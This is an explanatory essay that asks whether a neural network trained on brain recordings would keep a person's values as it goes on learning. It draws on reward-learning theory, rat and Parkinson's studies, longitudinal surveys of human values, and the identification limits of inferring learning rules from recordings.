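# Would a brain model trained on neural recordings keep human values as it learns and meets new conditions?

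## What is a recording-trained brain model, and what would stable values mean for it?

A recording-trained brain model is an artificial neural network trained to predict what a brain will do next. It learns from recordings of brain activity, usually paired with data on what the animal or person saw and heard and how they moved. The designers don't supply the brain's wiring or its learning rules. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are accurate, and the resulting structure may be nothing like a brain's.

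Some of the interest in such models comes from neuroscience, where a good digital stand-in would reduce the need for experiments on animals and patients. Some also comes from AI safety. In 2023, Foresight Institute, a research non-profit, brought thirty researchers together near Oxford to discuss whole brain emulation, which means running a brain's processes on a computer. Its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presented emulation as a route to software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

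People keep and revise their values through lifelong learning guided by inborn reward circuits. A network fitted to a person's brain activity may contain neither the circuits nor the learning, so its values could match that person's when it starts running and differ a year later.

### How such a model is built

Researchers record three things in parallel: the brain's activity, the stimuli reaching it, and the behaviour that follows. They then fit a network to a relation of this form:

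(x(t+1), a(t+1)) = f(x(t), s(t); θ)

Here x(t) is the recorded state of the brain at moment t, s(t) is the sensory input, and a(t+1) is the next action. The network is f, and θ stands for its weights. During training the network receives real recorded states and its output goes up against what the recording shows next. A method called gradient descent then changes every weight in the direction that most reduces the mismatch, and the cycle repeats over a great many moments. (In practice f usually takes in a stretch of recent history, since a single instant of a partial recording leaves out too much.)

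Once the fit is good enough, the developers can run the network without the recordings. The network's predicted state becomes its next input, and its predicted action moves a real or virtual body, which changes the sensory input. This mode is called closed-loop rollout, and it is the only one in which the model acts by itself.

Two quantities in the formula behave very differently. The state x changes from one millisecond to the next. The weights θ, once training ends, need not change at all. A living brain has a counterpart to θ in the strengths of its connections, which I will write as W, and those never stop moving. So a description of a brain needs a second line:

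W(t+1) = W(t) + u(W(t), x(t), s(t))

The function u is the update rule, by which experience changes connections. The fitting procedure does not require the model to have one. If its developers freeze the weights, the model can still react and retain information for a while through its ongoing activity, but it stores nothing new in its weights. The developers may instead let the weights keep changing by a rule they choose, which need not resemble the brain's.

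There is also a gap between x and the brain. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) uses B(t) for a person's brain activity and B\*(t) for the portion that imaging captures. A recording-trained model learns from B\*(t), so it can only infer what the scanner or electrode misses.

Structural emulation instead starts from a scan of the brain's neurons and connections, adds rules for how they work, and lets behaviour emerge. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, reserved the word "emulation" for this approach and used "simulation" for programs that match outward behaviour without the inner architecture, including large language models. A recording-trained model falls somewhere between, because it matches the brain's inner activity but not its wiring. Schons listed the growth and pruning of connections among the things a faithful emulation must contain. Structural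 models often leave this out too, but the omission is easy to spot in them because their parts are labelled, unlike those of a recording-trained model.

### Where the idea came from

*WBE and DRL* (2018), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, describes using brain recordings as a rich signal for ordinary deep learning to imitate, and credits a pseudonymous commentator, starspawn0, with spotting the idea. The essay presents this as a middle way between learning everything from scratch and scanning one brain in full, which it argues people discussing artificial brains had assumed were the only choices. In one version, researchers record many people's brain activity as they look at the same images, then train a seed network to match one person's activity after another until it has learned what the brains have in common.

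Gwern wanted to capture the generic algorithm that each brain carries out in its own way, not to copy a particular person. That makes sense if the goal is capable AI, but it complicates the question of stable values, because a network trained on recordings from many people has no single person whose values it should keep.

In his 2023 post *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that nobody will get a working brain by characterising neurons one at a time without understanding what they are for. In a comment on the post, Jacob Cannell agreed that this bottom-up approach seemed to require far too many resources. He proposed distillation instead, which means training a network on another system's input and output data. He reasoned that enough informative data from any computing system indirectly encode the structure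 that produced them, so a network trained on the data can recover some of that structure. He gave the example of image captioning, where a network trained on pictures that people have described has already distilled part of the human visual system.

The qualifier "some" is needed because data on what a system does constrain only the parts that shaped its behaviour during the recording, so dispositions that never came into play are not captured.

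At the Foresight workshop, Cannell, Gwern and others turned this into a plan called Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads. According to Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4* (2023), the team would record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, infer the structure of a neural network from the recordings, build a virtual twin, and use a scan of the mouse's wiring to match the twin's function to the animal's. The plan therefore combines recordings with structural data, and relies on structure more than its nickname suggests. The group estimated the cost at around $10 million and proposed comparing the model of a two-year-old mouse with the mouse itself on tasks new to both. This is a good test because a new task may require learning, while a test on leftover recordings might not. Participants voted to give the workshop's three small grants, the largest of them $3,000, to other projects.

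In his post, Byrnes says he would like an uninterpretable "binary blob" that runs one smart, kind person and can do nothing else, because nobody could tinker with it to make it more ambitious. He doubts that this is possible. The approach he expects to work would produce readable learning algorithms and drives, and people could then swap the drives for worse ones. A recording-trained network would be about as opaque as the blob but easier to alter. Changing its bits at random would probably break it, but people could easily alter it with more gradient descent, since that is how it was trained.

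*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) is the most ambitious theoretical statement of the idea. Mitelut uses "emulators" to mean recording-trained models, which Schons's use of the term would exclude. One network computes each neural state from the previous state and the stimulus, and other networks read off behaviour and reportable conscious states. Mitelut claimed that with enough sufficiently fine-grained data, such a system could become indistinguishable from its source, including in conscious experience, without containing any account of how the brain produces behaviour or experience.

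The claim rests on a conjecture of path independence, which holds that if certain neural states are sufficient for an experience, it makes no difference to the experience what caused them. Earlier brain states normally cause them, but an electrode or a computer could do so instead. As evidence, Mitelut pointed to surgery on awake patients, in whom electrical stimulation can evoke emotions, speech and an urge to act.

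I don't think the evidence fully supports the conjecture. Stimulation activates circuits the patient already has, and Mitelut grants that it probably engages specific ones, so we can learn little from it about a system that lacks those circuits. Values raise a further difficulty, because passing through a state slightly changes the brain by altering its synapses, and path independence covers only the state, not those changes. The rule that advances the neural state in Mitelut's equations is the first line above without the second, so it has no term for change through experience.

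Mitelut also argued that architecture should not matter, citing the universal approximation theorem. The theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any well-behaved function over a bounded range of inputs. It does not guarantee that training will find that approximation, and it does not cover how two networks with the same fit will respond to more training.

Mitelut was optimistic about the supply of data. Recording from 15 rodents for two years, with 128 sites each sampled a thousand times a second, would yield on the order of 100 trillion data points, about his estimate for the text used to train GPT-4. This comparison somewhat overstates the rodent data, because readings taken a millisecond apart at the same site mostly repeat each other. Mitelut leaves the question of whether practical emulators are possible to experiment.

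### What exists in 2026

Neither route is known to have produced a model of a whole human brain that acts and learns. Existing models cover parts of brains, or small animals.

The best-known recording-trained example models part of a mouse's visual system. Researchers recorded mice watching films made for people (Stanford University, 2025). *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, by Wang, Fahey and colleagues, presents a network that takes in the video, along with the animal's eye position and running, and predicts how neurons in several visual areas respond. The model uses behaviour as an input but doesn't predict it. Because the model makes no choices, we can learn from it about predicting a brain but very little about wanting.

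Structural models have come closer to controlling a body. A Berkeley group's 2024 model of the fruit fly brain reproduced activity involved in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, said it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. Dueweke (2025), in *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations*, reported a biophysical simulation of an entire mouse cortex.

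In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of natural speed. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and that they cut the synapses per neuron to between a fifth and a tenth of the real figure. Schons also lists what a viable emulation needs, including hormones and plasticity, and finds that no existing model has all of it.

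*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) ranked experimental data above hardware and algorithms as the main barrier to brain emulation. According to Schons's figures, the best recordings at single-cell resolution capture about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, half of those in the worm *C. elegans*, 2% in a mouse and almost none in a human.

Two newer efforts aim to train brain models on recordings. Netholabs, a British startup, says on its website that it records brain activity and behaviour in living animals to train "neural foundation models", and a directory entry gives its ultimate goal as scaling laws for whole brain emulation and human mind uploading. Both sources describe the company's intentions. In November 2026 Stanford announced a Digital Brain Project, which plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according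 to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours, or less than six days, per person. The functional MRI portion of the imaging measures blood oxygen and flow rather than the firing of neurons. The Transmitter added that questions remained about whether the project was feasible or would be scientifically useful.

So everything said about the values of a recording-trained human is, for now, inference from neighbouring cases.

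### What stable values would mean

I use "values" to mean lasting dispositions to seek or avoid things and to approve or disapprove of them, including what a system comes to want after new experience. A list of present preferences is therefore not enough to identify a system's values. Two people may want the same things today but respond so differently to flattery or boredom that in ten years they have little in common.

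Initial accuracy, stable values and trustworthiness are different properties that are easy to confuse. A model of a conscientious doctor is accurate at the start if it makes the choices she would make. Its values are stable if the same experience changes them no more than it would change hers, and in no other way. The model is trustworthy if other people can safely rely on it. An accurate and stable model of a cruel man is not trustworthy. The doctor's model might also become more obliging than she ever was, which would be a failure of stability even if her patients preferred it.

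Most proposed tests assess the model's initial state. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* called for evaluating predicted neural activity, embodied behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances. These demands are sensible, but a model could meet them all and still learn the wrong lessons from its next year of experience.

The model should be compared with the person as they would have changed, rather than as they were when recorded, because people are supposed to change. Byrnes's post gives the example of someone who eats a food, feels sick a few hours later, and may then develop an aversion to it. A copy that still enjoyed the food after the same illness would have kept its old preference but diverged from the person. The same applies when someone becomes a parent or discovers that a friend has lied for years. If the person would have changed, a copy that stays the same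 has diverged. Freezing a model's weights therefore does not automatically make its values stable in this sense.

No one can observe this comparison in full, because the recorded person will not live the model's life, and nobody could live it for a thousand years or in ten thousand copies. There is also no single right answer for the model to match. Mitelut points out that noise and chaotic dynamics rule out any threshold fixed in advance for when a model is close enough, so researchers have to choose their tests and tolerances. For values, the reasonable target is the range of ways the person might have turned out. With a model fitted to a hundred people, even that range is hard to define, and the best available standard may be how people in general respond to experiences like the model's.

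Several things could push a model outside that range, and the formula shows where each would act. Further learning changes θ, by a rule that may differ from the brain's. Over a long run, the model's own predictions replace recorded states as its input thousands of times. New situations supply an s unlike anything in the recordings. Changing the model's speed alters how much model time passes per hour of real time, and copying it starts many separate runs from the same weights. Giving the model more power leaves the equation unchanged but raises the stakes of the action, a. It may also put the model in positions the recorded person never held, where even a perfect copy might not behave well.

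## How do people keep and change their values as they learn?

People's values change with experience, and much of that change comes from learning about reward. Reward here means anything the brain's innate circuits mark as good, such as a meal or a friend's smile.

### Learning from outcomes

Suppose a woman tries a new café. The coffee arrives and she drinks it, which is the outcome. Innate circuits respond to the warmth and sugar and in effect give the experience a score, r. Her brain already holds an expectation, V, of how good the café will be. The gap between the two is the prediction error:

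δ = r − V

The error then changes the expectation:

V ← V + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves V. A higher V makes her more likely to go back. If she expects nothing at first, the coffee scores 10 and α is 0.2, her visits run like this:

| Visit | Expected value V | Score r | Error δ | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 3.6 |
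| 3 | 3.6 | 10 | 6.4 | 4.88 |
| 10 | 8.66 | 10 | 1.34 | 8.93 |
| 11 (stale coffee) | 8.93 | 0 | −8.93 | 7.14 |

Learning slows as the coffee stops surprising her, and one bad cup dents the habit without ending it.

Many rewards arrive long after the action that earned them. A fuller version of the rule, temporal difference learning, handles this by counting the expected value of the next step towards the value of the present one, so that value spreads backwards along a chain of steps. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of someone whose crush will date them only once they have a proper job. Two months later they are spell-checking a cover letter, a dull task that now has some appeal because they associate it with the romance they imagine.

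A network fitted to recordings of the woman's brain after her tenth visit might choose the café as reliably as she does, because it has captured the effect of V. But if it lacks r and the update, the stale cup won't lower the value from 8.93 to 7.14.

Many neuroscientists think that bursts and dips of the chemical dopamine carry δ to the synapses, where it helps determine which recently active connections change, but others disagree. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the literature and reported a new study of the capacity for reward that remains after dopamine depletion. They concluded that dopamine makes cues wanted, an effect they call "incentive salience", and that it causes neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning about it. The formula may therefore describe much behaviour correctly even if dopamine does something else.

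### Where the scores come from

The rule explains how V follows r but not where r comes from. Byrnes addresses that in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into two subsystems, based on whether their parts learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem, which does, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start out random, and its early output is useless to the animal. The Steering Subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which produce goosebumps in the cold, make an underfed animal hungry, and send the reward signals that train the rest of the brain. In Byrnes's simplified example, a human and a squirrel have vaguely similar learning algorithms, but the human brainstem rewards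 social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

The steering part needs its own crude senses. A mouse flees from a dark shape expanding overhead, which often means a bird. Its visual cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but genes can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so, so they can't wire those neurons to the escape response. Instead, the brainstem detects the shapes with a simpler visual system of its own. The same limit applies to debt and popularity, which no innate circuit detects directly. Byrnes therefore separates innate drives from explicit goals, such as wanting to get out of debt, which develop as drives interact with learned concepts.

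So a list of someone's innate drives wouldn't reveal their values. In an online comment, Byrnes makes the related point that a system trained on a reward X won't necessarily come to want X, even if it fully understands X. What it wants also depends on its experience and how it represents the world.

Neuroscientists broadly agree that innate circuits register hunger, thirst and pain, and that animals learn to seek whatever relieves them. The dispute is over how much of human morality and ambition also depends on innate circuits. Byrnes, who includes these circuits in what he calls the Steering Subsystem, takes the strongest position: "all motivations come ultimately from the Steering Subsystem, no exceptions." He argues that if someone says you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you can keep asking why until you reach something that already motivates you. In ethics, he thinks, you eventually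 reach the social instincts behind sympathy, loyalty and the sense of fairness. He also points to high-functioning sociopaths, including a couple he has known well, who can answer questions about justice correctly but aren't motivated by it.

Developmental psychologists tend to start their explanations of people's values with the influence of other people. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) write in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that the family is the most important setting for developing values in early childhood, and that in mid-childhood children emulate the preferences of people who matter to them. Societies with the same inborn circuits have also held very different views on honour and the treatment of animals. People sometimes change their minds because of an argument too, as when a philosophy student gives up meat.

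Byrnes can reply that a child copies her parents because their approval is innately rewarding, and that an argument about meat works only on someone who already minds suffering. That may be right, but it makes the strong claim very hard to test, because almost any value can be traced to some drive after the fact. His regress argument shows that reasons must stop somewhere, but not that they stop at an inborn drive, since they might stop at an adult's long-held commitment instead. The sociopath example suggests that caring about ethics requires some inborn equipment, which is weaker than saying that this equipment is the source of every motive. The Asterisk essay *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls Byrnes's synthesis "remarkable", but this is limited support because its writer had proposed something similar in 2016.

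Even if innate circuits only influence which lessons a person takes from culture and argument, a recording-trained model that lacks them could read the same books in the same company and develop different values.

### A cue that rats had learned to hate

Under the café rule, today's wants depend on yesterday's scores. Robinson and Berridge tested that assumption in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), using 12 rats that had never lacked salt. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

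The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went to it and sniffed and gnawed it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. When the salt solution later returned, the rats showed signs of liking it, but tasting it didn't make the lever more attractive. Some days after their sodium levels had recovered, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever.

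Rats relying on stored values alone would have had to taste the salt again before the lever attracted them, but these rats needed no new tastings. If the salt lever has a learned V of −10, a rat using only that value should retreat when it meets the lever again, because it has had no new outcome and hence no new error. Even if salt now scored +10, V would have to rise through experience. At the learning rate in the café example, it would pass through −6, −2.8 and −0.24 before turning positive on the fourth tasting.

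Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a model in which the brain recalculates a cue's pull at each encounter. Leaving aside later events, the pull is the learned value plus the natural log of κ, where κ stands for the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. In the state the rat trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the pull equals the learned value. If the learned value is −2 and salt deficiency raises κ to 20, the pull is about −2 + 3 = 1, and the cue becomes attractive. But κ can't boost wanting in general, or the sugar lever would also have become more attractive. The rat must remember that this lever predicts a salty taste, and some inborn rule must make that taste good when the body lacks salt.

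Recordings from dopamine neurons are consistent with this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats tasted salt in a normal state, their dopamine neurons' activity fell below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those seen earlier for sugar. So the reward r depends on the state of the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds this dependence to ordinary reward learning by including a drive that tracks how far the body is from balance. This accounts for the changed response to the taste. To explain an animal's first approach to the lever, before it tastes the salt, a model must also link the lever to the expected taste.

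Rats don't always adjust to a new need right away. Byrnes discusses work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. In a later test, when the rats were thirsty, they favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Robinson and Berridge think the salt experiment worked because it used a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive, whereas the thirsty rats had to choose an action by remembering its results. Byrnes puts more weight on timing. In the salt experiment, the lever withdrew after eight seconds and the salt came immediately, while the thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk over and open a flap. He notes that in an earlier experiment, flap-opening adjusted to hunger at once but lever-pressing did not. The two explanations are compatible, and under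 both, some changes of motive require experience and others don't.

In one sense the rats' values never changed. They had a lasting disposition to want salt when they were short of it, but nothing before the injections had triggered it. Recordings made before then would have shown the rats only retreating from the lever, and a network trained on those recordings could have predicted every movement correctly and still missed the disposition.

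### When treatment changes what people want

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, including those in reward pathways. Some patients then begin to compulsively gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, write that these behaviours typically result from dopamine-related treatment.

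*The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports pathological gambling in 1.7 to 6.1% of Parkinson's patients, compared with a lifetime rate of about 0.9 to 2.5% in the general public. These ranges overlap, and *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* (Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues, 2014) gives a wider range for adults in general, 0.4 to 3.4%. For impulse-control disorders as a whole, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports rates of 2.6 to 34.8% in Parkinson's patients. The rates probably vary this much because researchers chose and questioned their patients differently, so no single percentage is very reliable.

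The behaviour is striking because clinicians usually describe people with Parkinson's as cautious, rigid and uninterested in novelty, and such people rarely become gamblers. Still, the patients most at risk are relatively impulsive or have a personal or family history of drug or alcohol abuse, which suggests that their Parkinson's medication often amplifies an existing tendency.

Much of the evidence that the drugs cause these disorders comes from case–control studies, which compare patients with healthy people. Molde, Moussavi and colleagues (2018), in *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, pooled 14 of them, covering 2,371 patients and 2,168 controls. Because the patients both have the disease and take the medicine, this design can't fully separate the effects of the two. Comparisons among patients help more, though *Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in Clinically Defined Parkinson's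 Disease* covers one study that linked the disorders to agonist use and another that found no correlation. Doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs syndrome and for prolactinoma, a tumour of the pituitary gland, so researchers can look for the same behaviour in people without Parkinson's. Overall, the drugs probably cause the change in some patients, though most patients don't develop it.

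Reward learning offers one explanation. If a bet scores −1 on average and the drug adds 3 to every error signal, the learned value V settles at +2 instead of −1, and the patient learns to seek a losing game. On the incentive-salience account, the drug directly makes the betting shop more attractive, with no learning needed. The accounts differ on what happens when the patient stops the drug. A learned attraction would fade only as further bets turned out worse than expected, while a direct boost would fade as the drug wore off.

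In both cases a chemical change in reward signalling altered an adult's motives without any new argument or change of circumstances. A developer could do something similar by giving a recording-trained model an artificial reward signal that was slightly off. The cases are weaker evidence about what the patients approve of, because gambling disorder involves failing to resist an impulse despite severe consequences, and a patient may be appalled by what they are doing.

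### How much do adults' values ordinarily change?

The best figures for how much people's values normally change come from panels that question the same people for years. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Participants rated guiding principles covering nine values, including security, power and benevolence. The researchers measured stability with rank-order correlations, where 1 means everyone kept their place relative to everyone else and 0 means people's early positions were unrelated to their later ones.

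The average correlation was 0.53 between successive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. Self-direction, meaning independent thought and action, was the most stable value at 0.48, and power was the least stable at 0.38. Millennials, the youngest group, averaged 0.34, and baby boomers averaged 0.47.

These numbers overstate real change, because people answer questionnaires inconsistently. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites an average correlation of 0.75 when people repeat a values survey after six weeks. Few people change their values in that time, so 0.75 is roughly the highest correlation to expect even if values stayed the same. Dividing the Dutch figures by 0.75 raises them to about 0.71 between surveys and 0.59 over 12 years. The correction is rough because the six-week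 figure comes from other research.

Judging from the two corrected figures, people's values seem to fluctuate around a fairly steady centre. The six gaps between surveys averaged two years. If changes accumulated, with each gap preserving 0.71 of the correlation, the correlation after 12 years would be 0.71 to the sixth power, or about 0.13. The panel's figure is more than four times that. A model whose changes accumulated without any pull back towards a centre would drift much further than its human original over the same period.

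Rank-order figures miss any change that everyone shares, so average levels also matter. Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German panels. One followed 1,209 people, mostly highly educated peace activists, for 18 years, and the other drew on 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. Values kept changing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth. With age, people cared more about others' welfare, security and tradition, and less about success and power. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, using 10,860 people from the Dutch panel, also found more change among younger adults. Their larger sample also addresses a concern about the 12-year study, which kept only people who completed every survey and whose values may have been unusually stable.

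All of these studies rely on what people say about themselves. This is less of a concern because *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's descriptions of someone's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own. But a survey of guiding principles might miss a change in behavior, such as a new gambling habit.

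A single model can't be ranked against other people the way survey participants can, so the most useful comparison is with how individuals reorder their own priorities. Leijen and colleagues correlated each person's ordering of the nine values in 2008 with their ordering in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but a quarter of people scored below 0.47, and a few nearly reversed their order. A model of one person that scored 0.5 after 12 years of ordinary life would therefore be unremarkable. But the participants had human bodies throughout those years and mostly lived among families and colleagues who expected them to stay recognisably themselves. The surveys can't show how much of the stability came from the participants' brains and how much from their bodies and social surroundings.

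## Can recordings reveal how a brain learns, or only what it has learned?

Even if a network predicts the café customer's choices today, it will change the way she would only if it also has her update rule and her innate scoring of outcomes. If developers don't build these in, they have to hope that training will recover them from the recordings.

Statisticians call inferring a learning rule from recordings an identification problem. Recordings identify a rule if every other rule would have produced different recordings. If two rules would have produced the same recordings, a model can fit the recordings perfectly with either rule, so improving the fit won't show which one the brain uses.

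### Two learners with identical recordings

Two hypothetical people learn by the prediction-error rule, in which each outcome moves an expected value V a fraction α of the way towards the reward. The learning rate α is 0.05 for one person and 0.5 for the other. Both have received a reward of 1 so often that V has settled at 1. Their prediction errors are now zero, so V no longer changes at either learning rate, and a researcher who starts recording at this point collects the same data from both.

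Then the reward stops. Each trial multiplies V by (1 − α), which leaves (1 − α)ⁿ after n trials:

| Trials without reward | V when α = 0.05 | V when α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

After five trials, the slow learner still expects about three quarters of the reward, while the fast learner expects almost none. A model trained on the earlier recordings could fit them equally well with either learning rate, or with no learning at all.

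Earlier recordings would have made the two learners easier to tell apart. If both start from V = 0, five rewarded trials bring the slow learner to 0.23 and the fast one to 0.97. By trial 90, both are within 1% of the final value and the difference has gone. Much of the learning that formed an adult's values happened years before recording could have started.

Irregular rewards help too. Suppose the reward is 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin, so it still averages 1. V then keeps fluctuating around 1 with a standard deviation of √(α/(2 − α)), which is 0.16 for the slow learner and 0.58 for the fast one. A researcher who could read V accurately would soon tell them apart. Ordinary life is irregular in this way, so recordings of it should reveal something about how quickly people revise their opinion of a café. They may reveal much less about values that events rarely test. Someone can go years without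 having to give up anything out of loyalty to a friend.

The example assumes that recordings show only V and the prediction error. Two brains whose learning rates differ tenfold presumably also differ physically, so their activity might differ slightly even when neither is learning. But gradient descent adjusts the network only to predict the next moment better, so the network could use that difference to tell the brains apart without acquiring their learning rates.

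### Two rewards that always came together

The innate scoring raises a separate problem. Suppose two children, Ana and Ben, help at their grandfather's market stall every Saturday, and he gives each of them a sweet and a word of praise. Ana's brain scores the sweet as 1 and the praise as 0, and Ben's does the opposite. Both come to expect a value of 1 from a morning at the stall and turn up cheerfully.

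One week the grandfather stops giving sweets but keeps praising. With a learning rate of 0.2, Ana's expected value falls to 0.11 after ten Saturdays, while Ben's stays at 1. If he had kept giving sweets and stopped praising, Ben would have lost interest instead of Ana.

In general, let the score be r = a × sweet + b × praise. As long as the sweet and the praise always arrive together, the recordings determine only the sum, a + b = 1. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 fit as well as Ana's or Ben's, and so do 3 and −2, which describe a child who hates being praised but puts up with it for the sweets. Another hundred Saturdays like these wouldn't narrow down the values, but a few with praise and no sweet could.

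Adults' rewards often occur together. Most people who behave kindly are also liked for it most of the time. A model that had learned to treat being liked as its reward would act kindly throughout the recorded conditions, but might stop once nobody thanked it. The recorded person might also stop, but the recordings don't show whether they would. A correct learning rate wouldn't prevent this problem, because a model with the wrong reward would still learn to pursue the wrong things.

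### Changes that take hours or days

Even a recording made during learning can miss a slow process. Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* discusses how people go off a food that made them ill. The aversion forms if the nausea comes a few hours after the meal, but not if it comes seconds, minutes or a few days after. Byrnes cites research that seems to explain this through neurons in the insular cortex, where a new taste sets off two molecular processes. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one winds down after three hours and the other after eight. Signals related to nausea presumably interact with these processes while they last.

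An electrode records electrical activity but not these molecular changes. The network would have to connect the taste to the nausea four hours later, a gap of about 14 million samples at a thousand samples a second. It would also need enough cases to find the pattern, and a recording that lasts a few days may not include any.

Byrnes also lists changes in gene expression, meaning which genes a cell is using. Some neuroscientists believe that neurons store memories in the nucleus through these changes. Byrnes thinks human learning happens mainly in and around synapses, but he doesn't believe a modeller could ignore the nucleus. In the part of the hypothalamus that keeps the body's time, gene activity also follows a daily rhythm in support cells called astrocytes. These astrocytes influence when an animal moves about.

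His example of metabotropic receptors is the most relevant to learning. Many of the brain's receptors act immediately by changing the flow of ions into the neuron. Metabotropic receptors instead start a chain of chemical signals inside the cell, which can have almost any effect over almost any timescale and may even alter the neuron's plasticity rules. A researcher could correctly work out how someone's synapses change in one month, then find them changing differently the next.

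Byrnes aimed these examples at people who want to build a brain up from the measured properties of its neurons. Jacob Cannell, who favours training a network on input and output data, replied that the distribution of receptor proteins is many levels removed from anything such a network has to copy. His reply is good when the recordings contain both cause and effect. A network with a long enough memory could learn, without representing any molecules, that people avoid whatever they ate before falling ill. The reply is weaker if the effect appears after the recording ends or only once or twice during it.

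Researchers may also need to recover several kinds of learning from the recordings. *Learning, fast and slow* (2022) puts the gap between animals' fastest and slowest learning rates at about four orders of magnitude, which suggests that very different biological mechanisms are involved. A mouse learning to turn a wheel according to where a shape appears on a screen improves for about 10,000 trials, by which point it is right 85% of the time. A learning rule inferred from the mouse's task may explain little about how a person comes to distrust a friend after one lie.

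An analyst who assessed whole brain emulation in 2026 concluded that most demonstrations and feasibility estimates leave out plasticity, assuming that connection strengths between neurons stay fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. The analyst thought scientists could probably model how neurons signal from moment to moment, but considered the rules that update those connections over hours and days the critical uncertainty.

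Nobody can watch those rules operate across a living brain. The best microscopes for seeing synapses need dead tissue, so they show each brain at only one moment. Coarser measurements can follow a living brain over time, but each reading blends the activity of thousands of neurons or more, so different synaptic rules could produce identical readings. The analyst was therefore very sceptical that anyone could infer update rules from coarse measurements. This is a serious obstacle to modelling a human from recordings, because nearly all recordings of whole human brains are coarse.

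The assessment also offers a guess about what a slightly wrong update rule would do. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas small chemical differences affect how people learn and feel. Benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a variation in one amino acid of one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. A model with a faulty update rule would therefore probably stay coherent and recognisable, but its emotions and personality would shift, as they might after years of taking a drug. This is only an analogy, though it fits the Parkinson's patients who stayed coherent while their medication turned them into gamblers. If the guess is right, a few days of conversation with the model might reveal nothing wrong.

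### Can a network learn to learn by imitation?

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that a network trained to reproduce recordings of someone's brain would not pick up how that brain learns, even if the recordings covered years of learning.

Byrnes's example uses a deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error, adjusting its weights as it plays. It plays Breakout for a million steps and goes from playing badly to playing well. As it does, a second network, a transformer of the kind behind large language models, trains to predict its moves. The experimenter then freezes the transformer's weights and has it continue playing. If the Q-network also kept running, it might find strategies it had never used during those million steps, but he doesn't expect the transformer to do the same.

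The transformer learned through gradient descent, but its weights are now fixed. It has to use only its temporary activity to imitate a different learning algorithm, one that changes a network's weights millions of times, with each change building on earlier ones. Byrnes accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could consider every possible program, including the Q-network itself. A real transformer can represent only what its layers can compute, and training finds whichever of those computations comes closest. He also accepts that transformers can mimic a small number of learning steps. But he argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of steps lead is to carry them out with weights that change, and a model that does this no longer relies on imitation.

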